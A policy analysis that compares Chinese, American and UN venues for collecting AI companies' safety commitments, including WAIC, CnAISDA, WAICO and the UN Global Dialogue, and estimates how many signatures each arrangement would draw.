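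A rival forum does not necessarily harm cooperation in the long run. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that rivalry reduces the gains from cooperation at first, but that these losses prove how serious the dissatisfied states are and can lead the institutions to a settlement. By that reasoning, a Chinese text could be a step towards mutual recognition. But a pledge of six short commitments takes very little effort to write, so it is a weak signal of resolve compared with an intergovernmental organisation that has its own headquarters.

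In *Social States*, Johnston (2007) asked why China accepted limits on its own weapons when it had little to gain materially. He followed Chinese diplomats between 1980 and 2000 in four settings: the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiations on a nuclear test ban, the convention on conventional weapons and the security forum of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He distinguished three ways contact with other countries could have changed their behaviour. Newcomers may copy what everybody else does (mimicking), seek approval and avoid disapproval (social influence), or change their minds (persuasion). He concluded that growing contact with others in these institutions led Chinese officials to accept more restrictive commitments.

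If contact is what matters, a forum's effect depends on the kind of contact it allows. Mimicking requires established practices that a newcomer can observe. Approval only works if it comes from people whose opinion the newcomer values, and persuasion takes repeated discussion. A one-day signing ceremony provides an audience but little discussion, and a Chinese forum with no foreigners would lose most of the effect. Johnston's findings therefore support regular meetings between both sides more than moving the same text to Shanghai. The Chinese commitments closely copy the Seoul wording, which looks like mimicking, and the late signatures of MiniMax and 01.AI might be mimicking too.

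This evidence warrants caution. In *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, a review of the book, Olson (2012) points out that the interviews were anonymous and date from 1996 to 2001, when China was still relatively new to such institutions. China also refused to sign the Ottawa Treaty against landmines despite this contact, and the book does not examine how the other participants changed. A developer's policy staff also differ from the diplomats in Johnston's study, because they answer to executives who have to earn revenue.

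Asia Society ranked what Chinese contacts at WAIC 2026 wanted from the United States. Their top request was the removal of companies from American sanctions and export-control lists, which Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying for. None of the ranked requests concerned who should convene safety commitments. The conversations covered the whole relationship between the two countries, so the subject may not have come up. But if Western hosts were a major grievance, somebody would probably have raised it.

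### American objections to Chinese and UN hosts

The same inequality applies to American developers, and a Chinese host raises *P* for them. They have to consider the US government, which has spent two years rejecting international governance of AI, whether led by China or not.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told a UN meeting that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI (Axios, 2025). The administration's AI Action Plan also lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a policy, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Five months later, at a summit in New Delhi, Kratsios repeated the rejection and accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of maintaining "a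 general atmosphere of fear" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

The State Department has taken a similar line. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, as "highly skeptical" of supranational governing bodies, though he was open to working with allies on certain security threats. In June 2026 Helberg presented a declaration on AI opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on supply chains for chips, AI models and minerals. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he rejected a global framework and instead urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, through partnerships among free-market economies.

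By August the department was preparing to warn countries that they would lose their place in the American coalition if they joined Beijing's competing framework, according to a draft letter described in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina). Kazakhstan had already joined both. *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race* (Lazarus, 2026) adds that the letter was meant for the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, so the letter would put pressure on one of the governments that might otherwise help to connect Western and Chinese commitments.

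All of this concerns governments. Neither the speeches nor the draft letter would forbid an American company to sign a document in Shanghai, but a company that did so would invite trouble in Congress. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in May 2026 that members of both parties were urging officials to be careful in dealing with Beijing. The same newsletter covered a blog post in which Anthropic called for stricter export controls on China and stronger defences against intellectual property theft by the Chinese Communist Party. A company with that public position would find it awkward to sign a text from a body under a Chinese ministry.

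American companies seem to find it easier to take part in UN forums than in Chinese-hosted ones. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were due to brief the Security Council in September 2026, even though the US government rejects UN governance of AI. However, giving a briefing is much easier to justify than signing a commitment.

American participation in WAIC has declined. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) reports that Elon Musk debated Alibaba founder Jack Ma there in 2019 and remained a prominent participant until 2025. Henry Kissinger, AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part between 2019 and 2025. Musk, Kissinger, Hinton and Schmidt were all absent in 2026, when Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech for the first time. Only Musk ran a company that develops AI models, so their absence is weak evidence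 of corporate policy. American companies may also have attended less prominently, among the more than 1,000 that *2026 AI conference sets new records in scale* (China Daily, 2026) counted at the exhibition.

Some American companies still attend Chinese-hosted events when they have something to sell. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026, Global Times) reports that Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft exhibited at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. Days earlier, Washington had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. So a company with customers to meet at a Chinese-hosted event can tolerate the political consequences of appearing there. However, exhibiting creates no obligations, and a developer without Chinese customers would gain little from exhibiting or from signing a commitment.

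The Chinese hosts may not mind if Western companies don't sign. In DigiChina's forum, Johanna Costigan points out that Beijing's promises to respect other cultures and models of governance are not aimed at policymakers in Washington. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. A forum built for that purpose is unlikely to try hard to attract OpenAI.

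Washington's record is ambiguous in the same way as the Chinese companies', because Washington objects to the content as well as the hosts. In New Delhi, Kratsios complained that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" entrenches incumbents and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. Washington might therefore be unenthusiastic about a safety text even from the friendliest possible host. The most promising subject for a text may be misuse by criminals and terrorists. Helberg made an exception for security threats, and Asia Society judged that proposals about shared defence against cyber, biological and chemical misuse would do better in China than proposals about loss of control. In the inequality, a text limited to misuse might lower *P* for both sides, whoever hosted it.

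### Counting signatures under different hosts

Since each host puts off some companies, moving a text from one host to the other can lose as many signatures as it gains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five leading American developers and five leading Chinese ones. Each American developer has a 0.9 probability of signing a Western-led text and a 0.1 probability of signing a Chinese-hosted one. For each Chinese developer, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying each probability by five gives the expected number of signatories from that group.

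| Arrangement | American | Chinese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Western-led text | 4.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| One Chinese-hosted text | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Two matched texts, each signed at home | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

The 0.2 is close to the actual rate of two in nine, and the 0.9 for Chinese developers at home is somewhat above their rate of seven in nine. The 0.1 is only a guess, because no American company has signed the Chinese commitments and nobody has reported that CAICT asked one to.

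With these numbers, changing only the host would replace a mostly American list of signatories with a slightly shorter, mostly Chinese one. A neutral host that each developer would accept with probability *p* would collect 10*p* signatures on average. It would collect more than the Western-led text if *p* were above 0.55, but *p* would have to reach 0.9 for it to collect as many as two matched texts.

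The total of 9.0 assumes that the Chinese and Western texts contain the same duties. Suppose the Chinese text contained only a fraction *m* of the Western duties, and each Chinese signature counted for that much. The total would then be 4.5 + 4.5*m*, which exceeds the 5.5 from the Western-led text alone once *m* is above about 0.22. Even a poor match therefore looks worthwhile, but the average is misleading if one particular promise matters most. The Chinese commitments of 2024 contain no promise to halt a dangerous model, so *m* is zero for that promise. If Chinese companies treated the domestic pledge as a substitute for the foreign one, two such texts would produce 4.5 promises to halt, one fewer than the Western-led text alone. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI did not treat it as a substitute, since they signed both.

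The expected totals also don't show how uncertain the outcome is. If each of the five Chinese developers decides independently and has a 0.9 probability of signing, four or five will usually sign. If the ministry in effect decides for all of them, the average is still 4.5, but either all five sign or none do.

### Would the same companies have signed anyway?

The record suggests that a friendly host attracts some companies that would not have signed elsewhere. The Seoul list was open to late signatories in February 2025, but the five leading developers that signed only at home have still not joined it. The Seoul offer lacked whatever persuaded Tencent and Baidu to sign in China.

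A more serious version is that these companies may have signed at home because the text required only what they were already doing, so the friendly host added names without adding any restraint. The inequality is partly reassuring here. Companies that sign only when the host is friendlier have smaller margins than those that sign everywhere. If they expect similar benefits, their duties must be more burdensome, and duties are usually most burdensome where a company would have to change its behaviour. So a friendlier host should reach some of the companies whose promises would matter most, provided the text is demanding. Those companies would also be the most tempted to break their promises later.

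Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, shows that lobby groups and governments try to pick the venue whose rules favour them, and that the rules on venues can sort the hardest trade disputes into one institution and the easier ones into others. Something similar may have happened with AI, since few Chinese companies signed the text that includes the promise to halt a model, while most signed the one with easier promises. If hosts choose duties that their own companies will accept, a long list of domestic signatures partly results from easy terms.

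The sceptic is therefore probably right about much of the Chinese text of 2024. It required testing and documentation that a large developer would mostly do anyway, so the companies gave up very little by signing. There is no evidence about a demanding text from a Chinese host, because nobody has offered one. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 also supports the sceptic, since the company set limits on its own releases without a new shared pledge. If a Chinese forum now asked DeepSeek for the same limits, it would mostly be recording a decision the company had already made. Moonshot, which has signed neither list, would be a better test.

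## Chinese-hosted venues and what a company can sign there

If Moonshot wanted to make a safety commitment in China, it would have several prominent venues to choose from but very little to sign. Shanghai hosts the World AI Conference (WAIC), which drew Xi Jinping and the UN secretary-general in July 2026, and is now the seat of an intergovernmental AI organisation. Most texts from these venues concern what countries should do. A friendlier host can attract more company signatures only if it offers companies a document to sign.

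### WAIC as a diplomatic venue

WAIC began in 2018 and is still largely a trade fair. In 2025 exhibitors filled 70,000 square metres with more than 3,000 products and systems, according to the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal. Its diplomatic role is newer. Concordia AI notes that Premier Li Qiang's attendance in 2024 was the first by anyone of his rank, and that China held the first ministerial meeting there the same year. Li returned in 2025, when more than 30 countries and international organisations joined the second ministerial meeting.

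In 2026 Xi attended in person, along with the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, and 1,568 experts. For 2025, the portal reported about 1,500 guests. The categories differ from year to year, but governments seem to account for most of the growth.

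Safety gained prominence on the programme in 2025, though the number of forums on it barely changed. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, but in 2025 one of the main sessions, a three-hour plenary, dealt explicitly with safety for the first time. At that year's opening forum, Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". His warning about loss of control was more direct than anything in the companies' commitments.

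The Shanghai news site Sixth Tone reports that by 2026 Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, had seen more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, especially the risks that frontier models pose to them.

Chinese officials and companies study Xi's speeches for guidance, so his wording on safety matters. In *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". This is the closest the readout comes to discussing loss of control, a phrase it does not use. Li Qiang had also called for human control of AI at the previous year's conference, so Xi was giving more authority to an existing position rather than announcing a new one.

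In the same passage Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably a reference to American export controls. His specific offers were about development: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, application centres with six regional groupings, and access for 30 countries to a weather-warning system. The readout contains no request to companies about severe risks. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on the conference thought it was still unclear whether signals like Xi's speech would lead to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation. A voluntary pledge would add less if regulation were tighter.

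### The 2026 Chair's Statement

The conference did make a request of companies in its closing document, the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which the Chinese news site Jiemian published in English. Most of its 15 points concern matters such as industry, energy, data, jobs and trade. Point 7 repeats Xi's line about human control. Point 8 asks the world's leading AI companies to pursue research and development "with prudence", build guardrails into their language models, deploy frontier models safely and guard against systemic risks.

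This passage applies to OpenAI as much as to Alibaba. It also covers research and development, whereas the duty to test in the Chinese commitments starts only at the pre-release stage. But it doesn't specify how prudent a developer must be. If a developer finished a model that helps novices break into the controls of a power grid, it could not tell from point 8 whether "safe deployment" meant holding the model back or releasing it with a filter. The Seoul clause on thresholds would at least have required the company to write down its answer in advance.

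Point 8 opens with threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, so the drafters seem to have been thinking more of cyberattacks than of pathogens or runaway models. This emphasis may reflect the "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models" that DigiChina's introduction to its forum mentions among the US-China tensions before the conference.

No company agreed to the chair's statement, so a developer that ignores point 8 breaks no promise. The host normally issues a chair's statement on its own authority, without the participants' signatures, and this one has no procedure for companies to endorse it or report their progress. Chinese officials can still cite point 8 as the view of a conference that drew more than 100 countries and international organisations.

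The main sessions of WAIC 2026 probably did not produce another company pledge, although the conference was a natural occasion for one because the revised text of the companies' own commitments came out there in 2025. The Chair's Statement and the foreign ministry's readout each mention only one signing ceremony, for the treaty that founds the World AI Cooperation Organization, and neither mentions company commitments. The ministry would very likely have mentioned a new safety text signed by the leading Chinese developers at a conference that Xi opened, but the official accounts could have left out a smaller pledge made at a side forum.

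Individuals have gone further than companies in Shanghai. In 2025, StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the expert statement on red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series led by scientists from China, the United States and Canada. The statement also calls for developers to provide assurance that their systems are safe. Concordia AI lists Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, among the other signatories. People with ties to a Chinese developer and an American one have therefore signed the same text in China, though neither signature binds a company.

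### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) organised the 2025 safety plenary. It had first appeared that February at the Paris summit. Three months before Paris, the safety institutes of nine countries and the European Union had formed an international network in San Francisco, without China. China then had no body that presented itself as a safety institute, so its absence is weak evidence that it would have refused to join.

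CnAISDA's founders are research institutions and think tanks. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) names eight:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
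- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another think tank

Some of these institutions train their own models, but none of the nine leading developers is among them. The institute describes CnAISDA as "a collaborative network" that brings together its members' resources and experts, and mentions no separate staff or budget. A pledge needs somebody to collect signatures, read the companies' reports and complain when the reports are late. CAICT has done whatever work of this kind there has been for the Chinese commitments. For instance, it began gathering the signatories' examples of good practice in March 2025. CnAISDA contributed a platform and a name that foreigners would recognize.

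The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, concluded that the Chinese government's backing of CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". It expected tension between engagement abroad and a domestic agenda that puts economic growth first. It suggested WAIC 2025 as an early test of how seriously top leaders would engage with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow.

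Concordia AI found that Li Qiang's remarks at WAIC 2025 offered few updates on China's position on safety. But at the plenary, Huo Fupeng, from China's main planning agency, was the first official to publicly confirm that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". The concrete commitments that followed were the lightly revised company ones.

CnAISDA's activities since then fit Carnegie's interpretation fairly well. On 18 July 2026 it held a closed-door evening workshop during WAIC for more than 70 people, including delegation members from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. The computer scientist Andrew Yao opened it by dividing the risks of frontier AI into misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and cognitive erosion. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's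 safety work is. Participants discussed evaluation methods and mutual recognition of standards. The institute's account mentions no agreed text and describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with safety institutes elsewhere.

A wish for standing abroad could help safety commitments. If Beijing wants foreign institutes to treat CnAISDA as their equal, those institutes could offer, for example, joint tests or a regular seat at their meetings in return for more firmly worded commitments. This only works while the institutes value safety commitments, and Carnegie pointed out that the current US administration emphasizes opportunity instead. The Yao and Shanghai laboratory presentations suggest that some members care about the technical questions for their own sake, so their motives may differ from those of the officials who support them.

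CnAISDA offers companies a forum for discussion. Experts from enterprises in China and abroad attended the 2026 workshop, so a foreign developer could probably send someone. CnAISDA has no text for companies to sign apart from the commitments that CAICT administers.

### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

WAIC 2025 also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, three days after Washington published an AI Action Plan of its own. The Chinese plan contains 13 proposals, and Concordia AI's summary shows that its safety provisions are more practical than anything in the Chair's Statement a year later. They include:

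- risk assessments, targeted measures to reduce the risks, and emergency response
- systems for testing and evaluation, with shared platforms whose safety tests countries would mutually recognize
- a global framework for sharing information about threats
- ways to trace AI systems and outputs in order to prevent misuse
- a compliance system for open-source AI and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities

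Mutual recognition would interest companies the most, because it could save them money. Suppose a Chinese laboratory tests a DeepSeek model for its ability to assist cyberattacks, and DeepSeek wants to sell a service built on that model in a country that requires such a test. DeepSeek may have to repeat the test there unless that country's regulator accepts the Chinese result under mutual recognition. The two countries would first have to agree on what to test for, which laboratories to trust and how much a developer may change a model before the result expires. The plan proposes mutual recognition but doesn't settle any of these questions.

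Sharing information about threats is difficult for a different reason. A developer that reports a new way to get past its safeguards would help its competitors, and might also help attackers if the report leaked. Companies in other industries handle this by reporting to a trusted office that removes identifying details. AI developers would need someone to run such an office, and both American and Chinese firms would have to trust it.

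The open-source provisions fill a gap in the Seoul text. A compliance system could be the most useful part of the plan if it specified what developers should test before publishing weights. But "compliance" could also mean only checks on licences and copyright.

Concordia AI saw two obstacles to carrying out the plan. It was issued in WAIC's name, not directly by the central government, and it named no government body to implement it. A company cannot sign the plan, and there is no office where it could apply to join. The plan supports a central role for the UN and calls for the early launch of the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, both of which now exist. It leaves technical standards to established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

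Some of the provisions reappeared a year later in weaker form. The 2026 Chair's Statement calls on countries to facilitate mutual recognition of standards, but it mentions neither shared testing platforms nor a framework for threat information. A chair's statement and an action plan serve different purposes, so the omission does not prove that China has dropped the ideas, but nobody appears to have taken charge of them. CnAISDA could plausibly take on the testing proposals, since its 2026 workshop covered evaluation methods and the recognition of standards, and CAICT already assesses Chinese models.

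### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Unlike the Action Plan, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a treaty and a permanent structure. Li Qiang proposed it at WAIC 2025, when its location in Shanghai was still tentative. The 29 founding countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened. Nine more countries followed, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists eight of them: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

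The treaty needs three ratifications, not just signatures, to enter into force, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified it on 6 November and quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that China was the first country to do so. Two more ratifications were still needed.

#### Relation to the United Nations

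WAICO does not belong to any UN body. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes it as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. But the agreement refers to the UN Charter, and one of WAICO's listed functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, which gives WAICO some prestige but no UN mandate. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

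Magliveras argues that WAICO could still become influential at the UN. The UN has no binding rules on AI and no plans for a treaty, so if WAICO produced binding principles, UN bodies would find it hard to leave them out of their own drafts. However, Magliveras does not identify an article that lets WAICO's Council impose safety rules on members.

#### What companies can do there

Companies cannot join WAICO. Article 10 opens membership to all states, and SESEC reports that the Council may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. Magliveras describes only a financial role for companies. Under Article 9, WAICO may accept money from corporations and individuals if the Council approves and the contribution does not distort the organisation's purposes. It may also earn revenue from "cooperative projects", which he takes to mean paid services.

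Two other provisions might bring companies in later. The Council may set up working groups and could presumably decide who joins them. WAICO will also run a platform to match supply and demand among its members, and many of the suppliers will almost certainly be companies.

#### Whether the agreement contains safety duties

The agreement mentions safety as a purpose, which sets out what the organisation may work on. Under Article 2, members are to address the risks of AI collectively and promote AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy". Article 3, which restricts the organisation to civilian AI, adds the alignment of governance rules and technical standards. None of the articles that Magliveras describes imposes a safety duty on states or companies, such as a requirement that members make developers on their territory test their models for dangerous abilities.

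The Council could try to adopt a safety text of its own. It decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 38 countries ratified, the quorum would be 26, and if only a quorum attended and everyone voted, 18 votes would be enough. Magliveras puts the minimum for the original 29 members at 13, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 is 13.3, so it would take 14. He also worries that in the early months, with only three members and a quorum of two, a single vote could carry a decision if the other member present abstained.

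No member, including China, would have a veto under these rules. But a Council that wants consensus will avoid rules that China opposes, since China is the host and has by far the most advanced AI industry of any member. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities and asks whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards by default.

A binding WAICO rule would add little to the Chinese government's existing power to constrain the nine leading Chinese developers. All nine are in China, and Beijing would have to agree to the rule and then enforce it. The rule would not bind American developers in the United States, which is not a member.

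WAICO's members may matter more as customers. If the matching platform listed only suppliers that had signed a safety commitment, Chinese developers and any foreign companies the platform admitted would have a commercial reason to sign. This would raise *B*, the benefit of signing in the earlier inequality, without relying on a ministry's goodwill. No member is known to have proposed such a rule, and countries that joined to get cheaper access to AI might resist it because it would shorten the list of suppliers.

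### What a company can sign now

Only the commitments that AIIA and CAICT run can take a company's signature today.

| Venue or text | Convener | Who can sign | Who follows up | Foreign companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese commitments and 2025 Framework | AIIA and CAICT, with CnAISDA in 2025 | Companies | CAICT | None among the 22 signatories |
| 2026 Chair's Statement | WAIC's Chinese hosts | Nobody | No named body | Point 8 covers them |
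| CnAISDA | Chinese research institutions and think tanks | No separate text | Its member institutions | Can attend some discussions |
| Action Plan | WAIC's Chinese hosts | Nobody | No named body | No procedure |
| WAICO | China, then its member states | States | Council and Secretariat | Can give money if the Council approves |

The list was open to new signatories in 2025, so Moonshot could presumably still ask to join. It is less clear whether OpenAI could, because the 2025 text has an English version but also has "China" in its title. In the same session that ratified the WAICO agreement, the legislature removed Li Lecheng as head of the ministry that oversees CAICT. A new minister might revise the commitments or lose interest in them.

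Anything more demanding would need a new instrument, though its authors would not have to start from nothing. At WAIC 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a guideline for developers. It proposes red lines, and early-warning indicators that a model would reach before the red lines, in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
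- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research by AI systems
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between systems

The same researchers also tested 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed these thresholds. So a Chinese text with thresholds already exists, but it has no signing procedure. AIIA could attach these thresholds to its next revision instead of drafting new ones, or it could let each signatory publish its own.

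A shorter route would be a one-page declaration in which companies endorse point 8, which already covers companies of every nationality. Accepting prudence and guardrails would require almost nothing of a developer, so the signatures would be weak evidence about safety. A refusal might be better evidence of how a company views the host, because the duties would be too light to be a likely objection.

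China also hosts a body that is, at least nominally, for companies from several countries. The Shanghai government's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) describes an Enterprise Committee of the China-BRICS AI centre, which started work at WAIC 2025. (BRICS is the grouping named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.) The committee's first product was a guide to help AI companies expand abroad. A safety pledge could fit the committee's work, since buyers in new markets will want reassurance, but American companies seem unlikely to sign one there.

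A CAICT vice-president, Wei Liang, presented that guide. A developer choosing among Chinese venues therefore often has to decide whether to deal with CAICT and the ministry behind it. Tsinghua University is the most plausible alternative, since three of its institutes co-hosted the 2026 workshop that Americans attended. A pledge made at Tsinghua might cause a foreign company less political trouble at home than one made at a ministry's think tank. But Tsinghua has less to offer a Chinese company in return, because it runs neither AIIA nor CAICT's safety assessments.

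## United Nations, third-country and jointly convened venues

A pledge made at Tsinghua might embarrass an American company less than one made to a ministry's think tank, but the company's critics in Congress would still call the pledge Chinese. A neutral venue should avoid this problem. Several exist, and American and Chinese signatures appear together on more of their texts than the two governments' bad relations would suggest, but the signatories are nearly always governments or individual scientists. Only one neutral venue has a long record of taking promises from companies, and it was not built for AI.

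### Why Beijing calls the UN the main channel

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 that all parties should uphold the UN's role as "the main channel". Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides. He presumably had the United States in mind, since 35 countries had signed its statement on AI opportunity less than two weeks earlier.

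The UN suits Beijing partly because China has a permanent seat on the Security Council but does not belong to the G7 or the OECD, where rich democracies have written their own AI principles. Most UN members are also developing countries that want the infrastructure and training that China offers. An article in Just Security argues that China's image as a champion of multilateralism took shape in direct opposition to American export controls. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* adds that Beijing uses the word "sovereignty" to promote state control while working through multilateral bodies. Beijing's preference for the UN may still be sincere, since a government can like a forum both because every country belongs to it and because it expects to do well there.

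Beijing prefers the UN as a place where governments talk to each other, and Jia's reported remarks include nothing about what companies should promise. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) reports that in the UN's consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. A forum in which governments set the agenda will therefore tend to favour capacity-building, the subject Beijing prefers.

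### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, both limited to civilian AI.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. Each year they summarize existing research in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They could report, for example, that current safeguards often fail to stop models from helping with pathogens, but they could not tell a developer to withhold its model.

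Experts in a discussion summarized by Brookings thought the panel's first report took the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security, and noted that it identifies gaps in how risks are measured and reduced before release. These findings are probably the most useful thing the UN offers to anyone drafting a company commitment. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, and a Chinese developer could base its thresholds on evidence from a panel with Chinese members without seeming to follow a Western standard.

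The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), by the civil-society alliance CADE, reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries.

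The results were thin. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills persist.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

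CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* reports that civil-society groups had asked for red lines, including a ban on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The four areas include no red lines. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants called for a move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, but some of the experts at Brookings found the discussion itself abstract.

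In their Xinhua report from Geneva, Wang Lu and Chen Junxia mention two Chinese researchers who also spoke there. Xue Lan of Tsinghua spoke about scientific cooperation at a side event that his institute ran with a Swiss think tank. Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai and sits on the UN panel, presented the panel's findings on governance and reliability. He said many developing countries lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and write standards, and recommended open-source AI as an approach suited to local needs.

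Song treats safety testing as a kind of capacity-building, which could make testing easier for a Chinese company to discuss at the UN than limits on its own models. For instance, a developer could promise to help other countries test its open-weight models. The seventh commitment in the 2025 Framework, on sharing experience and narrowing the gap between countries, already has a similar aim.

### What a company can do at the UN

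The resolution allows companies to take part in the Dialogue as stakeholders and to help fund it, provided that the contributions are public. It contains no procedure for a company to make a commitment. An executive could announce one in Geneva, but nobody at the UN would be responsible for recording it or following up on it later.

Another UN-linked body involves companies more closely but does not ask them for safety commitments. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped launch a commission of about 44 heads of state, agency chiefs and executives. Brookings names senior figures from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Qualcomm and the Canadian developer Cohere. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

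Brookings names no Chinese executive on the commission, though its list is incomplete. If the full membership is similar, American companies are more visible in this part of the UN than Chinese ones, even though Beijing champions the UN's role and Washington rejects it. The American companies' presence also suggests that they risk little politically by joining UN work that imposes no duties.

Washington's opposition has grown as the UN bodies have taken shape. The United States did not force a vote when the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution. A month later, Kratsios spoke against international control of AI in a speech to the UN. In February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members, but the panel went ahead. This record is consistent with the United States tolerating talks but objecting when a UN body starts to look authoritative.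 Washington might well object to a UN register of company promises for the same reason.

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the co-chairs as the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea. As co-sponsor of the Seoul commitments, South Korea has already collected safety promises from companies, including Chinese ones. If the common understandings mentioned such promises favourably, a Chinese developer could cite a UN text as its reason for making them.

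The Dialogue's mandate includes no meetings after New York, though the General Assembly may renew it during a review of the UN's digital goals in the session that begins in September 2027. Company commitments need years of follow-up, which a body that may meet only once more is poorly placed to provide.

### The Global Compact as a model

The UN already has a procedure for accepting commitments from companies. Kofi Annan, then secretary-general, launched the UN Global Compact in 2000, and it now has around 20,000 companies from almost every industry. To join, a company's chief executive writes to the secretary-general and endorses ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The company must then publish a progress report every year. The Compact eventually removes companies that stop reporting, and has removed thousands.

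The Compact therefore penalizes failure to report, and a company can usually stay on the list however little progress it reports. The Compact does not check whether the reports are true. In 2010 UN inspectors criticized the Compact for lacking an effective system to monitor what participants did. Other critics call this "bluewashing", because companies can use the UN's blue flag to improve their image without changing their conduct.

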